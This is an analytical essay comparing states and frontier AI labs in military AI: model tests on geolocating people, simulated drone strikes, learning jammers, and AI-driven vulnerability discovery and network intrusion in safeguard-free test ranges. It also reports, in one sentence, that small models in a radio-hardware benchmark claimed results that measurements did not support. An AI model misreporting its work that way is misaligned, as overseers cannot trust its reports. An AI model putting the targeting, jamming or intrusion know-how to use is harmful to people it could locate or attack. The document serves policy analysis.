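In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* tested what general-purpose models could do without such integration. Some tests involved finding people, and others involved writing software for simulated drones.

In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs had been taken, without search tools. Half of Mythos Preview's answers were within 37 kilometres of the true location, and 23.7 per cent were within one kilometre. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street-level images, had a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene, which should have helped them.

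Another test used a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people. Mythos Preview placed their homes with a median error of 20.1 kilometres. For 135 of the users, at least one of six models reliably guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Most of those users had mentioned a street, a college building or something similar, but the models located 17 from clues such as slang, local events and sports teams. To check whether the models had memorised the dataset, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of some users, and the models did no better than they would have by always guessing New York.

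Models also had to link invented social media accounts that belonged to the same person. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes. The posts were artificial and often repetitive, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to predict how they would perform on real people's accounts.

These abilities would help an intelligence agency watch someone in a city. They are much less useful for aiming a weapon, which must be accurate to within metres. For the drone tests, each model wrote flight software, tried it in a simulator and revised it based on the results. The model did not steer the drone itself, so its slowness didn't matter once the software was written.

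| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo location, median error | 181 km | 37.0 km | 385 km |
| Strikes on a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Strikes on a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Strikes in all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |
| Drops within 5 m of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 53% |
| Drops within 5 m of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | Almost none |
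| Typical miss after losing satellite navigation | 15–20 m | Just under 30 m | Over 100 m |

Opus 5's overall strike rate of 20 per cent comes from 540 launches, 60 in each setting. Of its roughly 108 hits, 48 were on the parked, brightly coloured car. The model's strike rate fell to 8 per cent when the car's colour blended into the background. No model consistently hit camouflaged cars, evading cars or cars among decoys. The average therefore depends heavily on how many hard settings the testers included.

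Navigation failed in a similar way. When the satellite signal dropped out, about a third of Opus 5's flights ended within five metres of the destination. When a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position, every model did badly, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 5 at locating photographs but behind it at hitting cars, so the best model for one of these tasks may not be the best for another. Because both models are Anthropic's, the result doesn't show which lab would lead in which field.

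Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware. Its simulated images were simpler than real ones, which made the task easier in some ways, but real drones often have better cameras. The models had no internet access or human help, so Anthropic considers the results a lower bound on what they can do. Anthropic also uses the results to argue for limits on chip exports and for safeguards on open models. This gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, though it also reported the failures.

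### Simulation against combat

Opus 5's 80 per cent hit rate against a simulated parked car measures something different from the 70 to 80 per cent reported for Ukrainian drones. The Ukrainian estimate is more realistic because it covers real attacks on people who were hiding, moving and jamming, but there was no agreed rule for what counted as a hit. Anthropic counted every simulated launch by the same rule, so its figure is much better measured, but its easiest target was a bright car in an empty field.

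Simulation can also test far more cases than combat can. Anthropic could test five models on nine kinds of strike without building a drone, and it can repeat the tests on each new model. Combat is slower and more dangerous, but it includes problems that a simulator's designers didn't think of. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that armies find AI weapons harder to validate in peacetime than conventional ones, partly because engineers often can't tell what a model bases its decisions on.

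General-purpose models are now good at locating people from photographs and online posts, and at writing software that guides a simulated drone to a target in plain view. They still handle camouflage, decoys, evasion and false navigation signals poorly, even in simulation. Engineers can reduce some of these weaknesses with a better simulator, but they need a test range to find out whether the software works with a cheap camera on a vibrating airframe, and combat data to learn how the enemy is currently trying to fool it.

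This gives some support to the view that states lead, although the DARPA flights suggest that aircraft, ranges and permission to use them can matter more than secret data. The difference between models supports the view that labs lead. Sonnet 5, a weaker Claude model, hit the target in 0.7 per cent of the same 540 launches, so models may soon solve the hard settings.

Ukraine's drones fit the joint view best, except that the state combined its data with small, free models and didn't need a frontier lab. Other countries with data from a war could do the same, including ones that no leading AI company would sell to.

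Ukraine and Britain could settle much of this with unarmed drones on a test range. Every entrant would use the same drone, camera and onboard computer, and an operator would pick the target each time. One set of software would come from a general-purpose model using only public data, a second from the same model using the classified frames as well, and a third from Ukrainian developers using the classified frames. Human pilots would fly the same course by radio and by fibre-optic cable, to show how much each set of software improves on human control.

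The targets should include camouflaged vehicles, moving vehicles and decoys, and the testers should count a hit on the wrong vehicle separately from a miss. They would also need enough flights to compare the systems reliably, since a gap between hit rates of 70 and 50 per cent could easily arise by chance over 20 flights each, but probably not over 100. After the first round, the testers should change the camouflage and jamming, give every team a week with the same new footage, and fly again. The second round matters more because an enemy would make the same kind of changes.

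## Electronic warfare: learning systems with few civilian counterparts

In electronic warfare, each side tries to jam or deceive the other's radars and radios while keeping its own working. Whether they expect states or labs to lead overall, people on both sides of the debate think states are most likely to lead in this field, largely because the useful recordings of radar and radio signals are secret. That secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much the states' systems can do.

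### Radar, jamming and the threat library

A radar sends a pulse of radio waves and detects the echo. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 200 microseconds came from an aircraft about 30 kilometres away. The aircraft can carry a jammer that drowns the echo in noise, or one that sends back a copy of the pulse. If the copy is stronger than the real echo and arrives 10 microseconds later, the radar may place the aircraft 1.5 kilometres beyond its true position.

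A false echo works only if it resembles the pulse that the radar is set to detect. Military aircraft therefore carry a threat library, a database of known radars with the features that identify each one and a countermeasure against it. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, who managed electronic warfare research at DARPA, compared this to a playbook. The military surveys the enemy's radars before the war and programs a response to each.

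The playbook suited older radars, whose circuits fixed the kind of pulse they could send. In a software-defined radar, a programmer can change the waveform (the shape, length and timing of the pulses) without changing the hardware. For example, the library might list a radar that sends a one-microsecond pulse 1,000 times a second. If a software update makes the pulses longer and the gaps between them irregular, the jammer may find no match, or it may match the pulses to the wrong radar and use a countermeasure that has no effect.

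Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017) distinguishes these unknown radars from adaptive ones, which sense their surroundings and can design a new waveform for every transmission. An adaptive radar would make even a perfect library out of date within moments.

Updating the library takes a long time. An engineer at the defence company BAE Systems told C4ISRNET that troops used to record an unfamiliar signal and send it to a laboratory, which delivered a countermeasure months later (*What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare*, 2016). *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) found that the US Air Force now needs much faster updates than its reprogramming system was designed to provide.

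### The cognitive loop

Cognitive electronic warfare is the attempt to do that laboratory work during the mission. "Cognitive" means that the system keeps learning after delivery.

The system first separates the radar's pulses from other signals in the area. It then classifies the radar, perhaps as a known model or only as something that behaves like a tracking radar. It chooses a response, transmits it and monitors what the radar does next. If the radar stops following the aircraft and starts searching again, the response probably worked. The system then updates its estimate of how well that response works against that radar and repeats the cycle.

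All of this must happen within milliseconds, on a computer that fits in an aircraft and may have no link to the ground. Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, notes that a single military transmitter and receiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings. Even ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, and trying each combination ten times would take more than 10,000 attempts. Haigh also warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before the system has observed it twice.

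The system therefore can't start from nothing. Haigh's solution is to build in what engineers already know about radar physics and to train a large neural network before the mission. In flight, the system retrains only a small final part of the network, which it can do quickly and with few examples. Old recordings are useful even against a new radar, because the network learns from them which features of a signal tend to matter.

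### Learning which response works

Suppose a jammer has three possible responses to an unfamiliar radar and has tried each ten times. Response A worked twice, B five times and C seven times. C has the best record, but after so few trials there is still about a one-in-five chance that B is better, assuming every success rate was equally plausible beforehand.

The jammer could check by trying B again, but it would risk more failures. Its 30 trials produced 14 successes. If C's true success rate is 70 per cent, using C from the start would have produced 21 on average, so the jammer gave up about seven successes while learning. In real use, each failure may give a missile crew a clear view of the aircraft.

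Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. One standard method, UCB1, adds a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *m*) to each option's success rate, where *n* is the total number of trials and *m* is the number of trials of that option. After the 30 trials, every bonus is 0.82, so the scores are 1.02 for A, 1.32 for B and 1.52 for C. The jammer uses C, and each further use shrinks C's bonus while the other two grow slightly. If C keeps working 70 per cent of the time, the jammer uses it eight times in a row before trying B again.

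*Jamming Bandits* (2014) proved that a jammer can learn the best strategy against a radio link this way without knowing beforehand how the link works. The paper was openly published, so the basic mathematics of a learning jammer is public.

The simple method assumes that each response has a fixed success rate, but an adaptive radar can change those rates. Suppose the radar's crew notices C and changes the waveform so that C never works again. A jammer that only compares averages will need five failures in a row before C's record drops below B's, at 7 out of 15. If C had worked 70 times out of 100, it would take 41 failures. The jammer can react faster by giving old results less weight, but then it has less evidence for each choice and must explore more.

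Hidden reactions are harder to deal with. The jammer has no access to the radar crew's screen, so it infers success from the signals the radar sends. If the crew keeps sending tracking pulses after losing the aircraft, the jammer will record a failure. If the crew hid half of C's successes this way, C would appear to work 35 per cent of the time and B would look better. More trials would only increase the jammer's confidence in the wrong answer.

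A radar can't hide everything, because it has to search for an aircraft it has lost. BAE Systems' John Tranquilli told Military Embedded Systems that his team's models infer the effect of jamming from what a radar must physically do to perform its task. Researchers are also designing radars to learn about jammers, as in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026).

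### What DARPA showed, and the doubts in 2016

DARPA ran two programmes to build such systems. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) was meant to help aircraft counter radars not listed in any library. According to DARPA, the system should isolate an unknown radar's signal, work out what threat it poses, create and transmit a countermeasure, and judge the result from the radar's visible behaviour. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) had similar aims for radio communications. DARPA's *BLADE* lists that programme as complete.

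BLADE had the more public test. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (June 2016) reported that engineers had flown the software for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft. More than 25 people from several government organisations watched the system detect, analyse and jam instrumented military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links on the ground. Lockheed Martin said it did this in "minutes, not months".

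The report is Lockheed's own press release and includes no success rate. The testers' instruments would have shown whether each link really failed, so the figures probably exist. The release also has no information on whether the radio operators tried to mislead the jammer.

Less is public about ARC. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (November 2016) announced another $13.3 million, which brought the company's contract to $35.5 million. The company said its system had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", where the jammer's output affects what it receives next. It planned to test the system against the most advanced radars in the American inventory and then move it to fighter jets. The company did not publish results from either stage.

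A month later, Werner Dahm, who chaired the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, called cognitive electronic warfare the "Holy Grail" of the field. The board had spent part of that year studying how to respond to uncertain and adaptive threats. Dahm told reporters that a truly cognitive system would enter an area knowing nothing about the enemy's equipment, provoke it, watch how it responded and quickly find something that worked. Simpler adaptive systems could not do this, but Dahm thought they had surprising benefits and were realistic for the Air Force to build.

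Dahm's view is compatible with BLADE's flight tests, because a system can learn to jam a new radio on a test range and still be far from handling an enemy's air defences. Tilghman was more optimistic and expected the technology to be available in five to ten years. He also argued that electronic warfare was a good place to use AI because operators could correct a jammer's bad decisions almost immediately. That may be true of a jammer aimed at radios, but Haigh's warning about rare radar modes suggests that a pilot might not have the chance to correct a mistake.

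### What forces had by 2026

Avionics reported in 2018 that the US Navy planned to add machine learning to its jamming aircraft, the Growler, around 2025. The programme, Northrop Grumman's REAM, was meant to improve the aircraft's response to unknown and adaptive radars. This plan is weak evidence that the system reached the fleet and even weaker evidence that it works.

Contractors have also described intelligent systems already on ships. In 2017, Lockheed Martin's Joe Ottaviano told Military Embedded Systems that a version of the Navy's SEWIP electronic warfare system was designed to deal with adaptive radars. But he said testing was his team's biggest challenge, and that the team was still working with the Navy on how to define success.

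Colonel Larry Fenner, commander of the US Air Force's spectrum warfare wing, said of cognitive electronic warfare, "I just don't see that we're there yet" (*Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He said no component on an aircraft could do in flight everything his engineers did at bases in the rear. The wing supplied data to more than 75 kinds of aircraft and other equipment, and what worked for one often didn't work for another. Fenner also worried about getting recordings back across the Pacific if China cut American communications.

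The Air Force created the wing in 2021, so Fenner was speaking at least five years after BLADE's flight tests. He listed funding among his problems, which gave him some reason to stress what was missing, and he might not have mentioned a secret system that worked. Still, his detailed account of engineers spending hours on a single signal suggests that learning jammers were not in routine use.

Ukraine is the most likely place for rapid progress, because both sides get feedback every day. *The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reports that Russian and Ukrainian forces increasingly use AI to jam each other and to avoid jamming. A Ukrainian unit also says it used a radio signal to send two ballistic missiles into the Dnipro River. If true, this shows how effective electronic warfare has become, but it is not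 evidence of a system that learns by itself.

The European evidence is mostly announcements. In June 2026 the German company Helsing presented an autonomous aircraft for electronic attack, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*. In July the Australian company DroneShield made the narrower claim that its new detector could identify drone signals missing from its catalogue, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*. That would cover the sensing and classifying steps of the loop, but not choosing a response or judging its effect.

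Chinese institutions publish a lot of related research. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cai, Han and colleagues trained software to place radars so that they resist jamming. Two of them work at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company. The paper shows that Chinese engineers are interested in this problem, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese forces have fielded.

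### The nearest civilian work

The closest civilian counterpart is cognitive radio, which senses which frequencies are busy and adjusts its transmissions accordingly. Haigh says that cognitive radio and radar handle "adversity" while cognitive electronic warfare handles "adversaries". A civilian radio also usually gets an acknowledgement from the receiving radio when its message arrives, whereas a jammer's target doesn't report whether the jamming worked.

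DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge was closer to cognitive radio than to jamming. Competitors had to design radios that could share a crowded band without a human dividing it up. Tilghman, who also oversaw the challenge, expected the technology to benefit electronic warfare. But the challenge rewarded cooperation, so the radios did not need to hide whether they were receiving each other's signals. It therefore left out the hardest part of the military problem, which is that an enemy does hide this.

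Civilian researchers also have public collections of radio signals. The best known, such as RadioML, are mainly for teaching software to recognise a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave. *Radio-FM* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of models on 15 radio and radar datasets and got the best results on 13 of 15 benchmarks. The models did especially well when they had few examples of a task, as a jammer does when it faces a new radar.

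Most of this data is artificial, however. In *MERLIN*, Shen, She and colleagues (2026) assembled almost 36 million signals, including 12 types of radar jamming, but less than 2 per cent were real recordings. They blamed the shortage of good public data partly on confidentiality.

Several groups tested general-purpose models on radio signals in 2026, with very different results:

| Test | What the general models received | General models | Specialised model |
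|---|---|---|---|
| Signal recognition and measurement (Shen and colleagues) | The signal written out as numbers | GPT-5 23%, Claude Sonnet 4 32% | 78% |
| Naming the modulation (Han and colleagues) | Pictures of the signal | GPT-5 12%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29% | 72% |
| Naming the wireless technology and link direction (Zou and colleagues) | A picture of the signal | Qwen2.5-VL 5% | 99.6% |
| Measurement, analysis and design (Zhang and colleagues) | The raw file, with tools to write and run code | GPT-5.5 79%, Grok 4.5 78% | Not tested |

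The poor results are about what guessing would produce. Each question in the tests by Shen and colleagues and in *PReD* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had five options, including "unable to answer". *RF-GPT* (Zou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates that random guessing would score about 5 per cent on its task.

But a long list of numbers or a picture is an unnatural way to give a language model a radio signal. An engineer would write a program to analyse the recording, and Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMRB*, let the models do so too. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting the models write programs, because the tests differ so much and GPT-5.5 is much newer than GPT-5. Still, the improvement suggests that the earlier scores greatly understate what general models can do.

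Zhang and colleagues also found that the average score of 14 models fell from 85 per cent on basic measurements to 53 per cent when three to five transmitters shared the band. When asked to design a system to work in a crowded band, the models averaged 21 per cent and the best scored 40 per cent, while a conventional program of about 1,000 lines scored 76 per cent on the same problems. The models usually knew the right formula but attached a measurement to the wrong transmitter or missed a transmitter. A jammer over a battlefield would have the same trouble and would face many more signals.

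Some of this weakness is easy to reduce. GPT-5.5's design score rose from 35 to 48 per cent when a fixed program first marked the busy parts of the band and the model later checked its own answers. The benchmark appeared before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may well do better. On the other hand, all the signals were simulated from textbook descriptions, and none of the transmitters took countermeasures.

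Zou and colleagues report that, in a follow-up study with live radio signals, their specialised model scored 96 under familiar conditions but 40 on weak signals under unfamiliar ones. Two of the benchmarks also asked for jamming or anti-jamming strategies, and general models scored close to zero on these tasks. But those scores measure how closely the wording of each answer matched a reference answer, not whether the strategy would have worked.

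*LoopHIL* (2026) comes closer to a real test by connecting language models to radio hardware and using instruments to check whether the models have built a working link. Small models often claimed results that the hardware measurements didn't support. A jammer controlled by such a model would need an independent way to check whether its jamming worked, and an enemy would have good reason to prevent that check.

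Three of these studies (Zhang et al., Shen et al. and Han et al.) have authors from China's National University of Defense Technology. Military researchers are therefore publishing tests of companies' general models, and at least some of both the military and civilian work is public.

### How strong the military lead is

States and their contractors are ahead of frontier labs in jamming, which labs have little chance to practise. The evidence that they also lead in jammers that *learn* is much weaker. It consists of one witnessed flight test without published scores, several contractors' claims, and reports of increasing AI use in Ukraine. Fenner's assessment is evidence against such a lead. Judging by public information, electronic warfare is the hardest to observe of the fields in which states might lead, and it would be premature to call it their clearest success with AI.

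General-purpose models may become useful first in military laboratories away from the front. Fenner wanted AI there to pick out unusual signals and help design countermeasures, so that engineers could deal with hundreds of signals at once. A model can spend minutes on that work, and a person can check it. Aircraft need faster answers, which favours small specialised systems. Even the smaller version of Zou and colleagues' model takes about 0.3 seconds to produce an answer from a recording on a powerful data-centre chip. The most likely near-term gain therefore comes from using a company's model to analyse an air force's secret recordings.

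The way air forces organise this work could give outsiders some evidence of how well learning jammers perform. If the jammers performed well in flight, aircraft would depend less on updates from the rear, and units like Fenner's would spend less time writing them. An air force that keeps hiring engineers to update threat libraries by hand probably doesn't trust its jammers to learn alone.

Better evidence would have to come from the radar's crew, who know whether they lost the aircraft. On a test range, the crew should use waveforms that the jammer's developers have never seen, change them during the flight and sometimes fake a reaction to the jamming. An ordinary jammer with an up-to-date library should fly the same course for comparison, because beating an outdated library proves little. The air force could publish how often each jammer succeeded, and how long it took, without describing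 the waveforms.

To compare a general model with a contractor's system on the same data, an air force could release recordings of a retired radar and build a simulator of it. If the general model did about as well, the states' advantage would depend mainly on keeping recordings secret, and a leak or a captured radar could remove much of that advantage. If the model did well against fixed waveforms but badly once the radar adapted, practice against live opponents would matter more, and a lab would find such practice much harder to get than recordings.

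## Cyber operations: exploit stockpiles and network access against frontier models

Whether AI labs or intelligence agencies are ahead in cyber operations depends on the stage of the operation. An air force keeps its radars' wartime signals secret, but its office computers probably run Windows, which an AI lab can search for flaws as easily as an intelligence agency can. The lab can't explore the air force's own network in the same way. Intelligence agencies have spent decades getting into such networks, and they keep secret stores of flaws that nobody has reported to the software's makers.

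### From a flaw to an effect

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its maker meant to prevent, such as opening a file without the password. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, usually a short piece of software. A vulnerability the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An agency that finds or buys zero-days may secretly stockpile exploits for them instead of telling the maker.

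Long-held access means that an intruder has set up and kept a way into a particular network. This might be a hidden program, a stolen password or a bribed employee. Access that began with a zero-day can outlast the fix, because patching the flaw doesn't close other ways in that the intruder has since set up.

Suppose an agency wants a foreign defence ministry's war plans. It has to find a flaw in something the ministry uses, perhaps its mail server, build an exploit that works reliably, and get the exploit to the server. Once inside, it must reach the computers that hold the plans and stay hidden while administrators replace machines and change passwords. It can then copy the plans, or alter them on the day a war starts. An agency with a stolen password may be able to skip finding a flaw and building an exploit. But if the agency can't reach the server, even a reliable exploit is useless.

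### How quickly a stockpile goes stale

A zero-day exploit works until someone else finds the flaw and users install a fix. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* compared flaws to a supermarket's stock, where bread goes stale quickly but salted herring keeps.

In 2017, Ablon and Bogart tried to measure this for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They had rare access to data on more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, about 40 per cent of which were still not publicly known, according to Federal Times. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Building a working exploit took a median of 22 days after the flaw was found.

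Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reported that a quarter of the flaws studied were gone within 1.5 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The researchers found no characteristic that an agency could use to predict which of its flaws would last.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile each year. If that rate holds steady, about 75 per cent of the stockpile (0.943<sup>5</sup>) is still secret after five years. If outsiders found half of what remained each year, only about 3 per cent (0.5<sup>5</sup>) would still be secret.

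| Share lost each year | Left from 100 exploits after one year | Left after five years | New exploits needed each year to keep 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94 | 75 | About 6 |
| 12.7% | 87 | 51 | About 13 |
| 21.9% | 78 | 29 | About 22 |
| 50% | 50 | 3 | 50 |

The estimate that 75 per cent of a stockpile would remain after five years may have been too optimistic even in 2017. A steady loss of 5.7 per cent a year would give flaws an average life of about 17 years, but the same RAND study, using a different method, put the average at 6.9 years. That shorter life corresponds to a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year, which would leave roughly half the stockpile after five years.

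The middle rows of the table use percentages from Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017). *Taking Stock* studied how often different people find the same flaw, and reported a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent overall, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for its Android phone software. These aren't annual rates, and more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. The middle rows show only what would happen if a stockpile lost the given percentage every year.

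The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. People who report flaws for rewards tend to search the same popular programs with the same tools, so they often find the same flaws. An agency may search less popular programs, in which case RAND's data would be the better guide. But an agency also wants exploits for the phones and browsers its targets use, and there it competes with everyone else looking for flaws.

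In an earlier version of their paper, Herr and colleagues estimated that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had then rediscovered. That figure depends on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery rates this high, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each decision more closely. RAND's researchers had also considered the opposite case, in which an adversary doesn't know about a flaw. Disclosing it then lets the adversary fix its systems while keeping its own secret flaws in reserve.

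### The leak of 2017

An agency can also lose its stockpile all at once. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the NSA had developed. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows file sharing, and the NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years.

Other attackers soon built it into their own software. According to the newsletter essay *Cyber Superstorms*, the WannaCry worm encrypted more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries within days, and the NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

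The leak is unusually good evidence that a state can lead in this field, since the NSA had a powerful exploit for years before the public knew of the flaw. It is also evidence that such a lead is easy to transfer, because a rival can copy a stolen exploit within seconds, whereas it would still have to fit a stolen jammer to an aircraft.

Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry spread, and the worm worked because many people hadn't installed it. Attackers who will accept any victim often don't need zero-days, so stockpiles of them matter most for attacking a particular, well-defended target.

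### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*, the model had found thousands of zero-days, 99 per cent of which were still unpatched. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether one of them had already found it and kept it secret.

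Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Anthropic also tested how quickly Mythos could exploit flaws that software makers had already fixed. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers users who are slow to install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model worked on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and crashed the system with 18 of them. It built eight exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. RAND's median of 22 days isn't directly comparable, because its exploit writers had no published fix to learn from. A state with no stockpile could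 still use this method against anyone who updates late.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index that combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement was real and large.

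The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws at 21 major organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving defenders up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in Mythos's results, though other AI tools had already checked the code.

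It makes little difference to a stockpile, though, whether the new flaws came from a more capable model or a bigger budget, because an exploit stops working once users install the fix.

By November the spending had become much more efficient. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single $1.2 million run in which a model found, confirmed and wrote fixes for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, at about $1,270 each. All of them let someone with limited use of a computer take full control of it, so they help an intruder who is already inside. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

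Some flaws still seem to be beyond the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard tasks, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". If an agency's most valuable exploits are of that kind, they may stay useful for a few more years.

### The test on classified systems

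On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An American official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which SecurityWeek carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together. It had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stressed that this was an exercise and that nobody had broken in from outside. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

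Warner describes at least three stages of an operation, and the official describes one. Both could be describing the same briefing, since people often say a tester "got in" when the tester has only shown a way in. The official's account is safer to rely on because the official claims less, though an anonymous official has a reason to play down vulnerabilities in secret networks.

Neither account covers what access Mythos had at the start. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so the agencies must have given it a connection, the software's code or both. A foreign hacker would first have had to obtain one of these.

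Even the narrow version casts some doubt on the view that states lead in finding flaws. The NSA is responsible for the security of many of these systems and has some of the best hackers in the world. If a company's model found serious flaws within hours, the agency had either missed them or left them unfixed. Old government systems have many known problems that nobody has had the money to fix, so the second explanation is quite possible. A list of the flaws the NSA hadn't known about would settle this, but the agency is unlikely to publish one.

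### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest public test is Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company with sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as better protected than The Last Ones, with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

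The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. A model started on a computer connected to the network, with no password for any section. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the password belonging to the research section's main administrator. AISI gave the models this goal but no directions. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

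Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as an agency would want to. The computers ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest fixes. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

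A mistake in the simulated router also helped the models. It let them send messages that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Because nobody was watching for intruders, the test couldn't measure whether the models would have stayed hidden.

It did show that a general-purpose model can get through a well-protected network, which used to require a skilled team. Eight months earlier, the best model had failed in 7 of 10 attempts on a much weaker network. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

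### What a state can prepare in advance

People who expect states to lead can accept all of these results and reply that finding flaws was never the hardest part. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and came to light in 2010, used several zero-days. But the plant's control network had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware in, probably on a USB drive. The malware also acted only when it recognised a particular arrangement of motor controllers, so its makers, whom most experts believe to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of that plant. Attackers with a model that could find the same zero-days in an afternoon would still have needed a way to carry the malware in and a description of the equipment.

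A state can also build its access into a product before the victim receives it. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The update would have let the intruders in even if the customers' own software had no ordinary flaws. *Cyber Superstorms* leaves SolarWinds out of its count of major crises because better tools for discovering vulnerabilities would not have made such an attack more likely.

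Agencies can also hold network access for years before using it. American authorities reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. The hackers relied heavily on valid accounts and tools already installed on the machines, which made them hard to tell from ordinary administrators. They stole little, and the authorities believed they were preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict.

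Cutting the time to build an exploit from 22 days to one shortens a two-year operation by about 3 per cent. The time saved matters far more to an agency that wants to enter a hundred networks at once, or to a country with only a few people who can write exploits. So better models may increase the number of operations more than they improve the best ones, and they may help weaker states more than the NSA.

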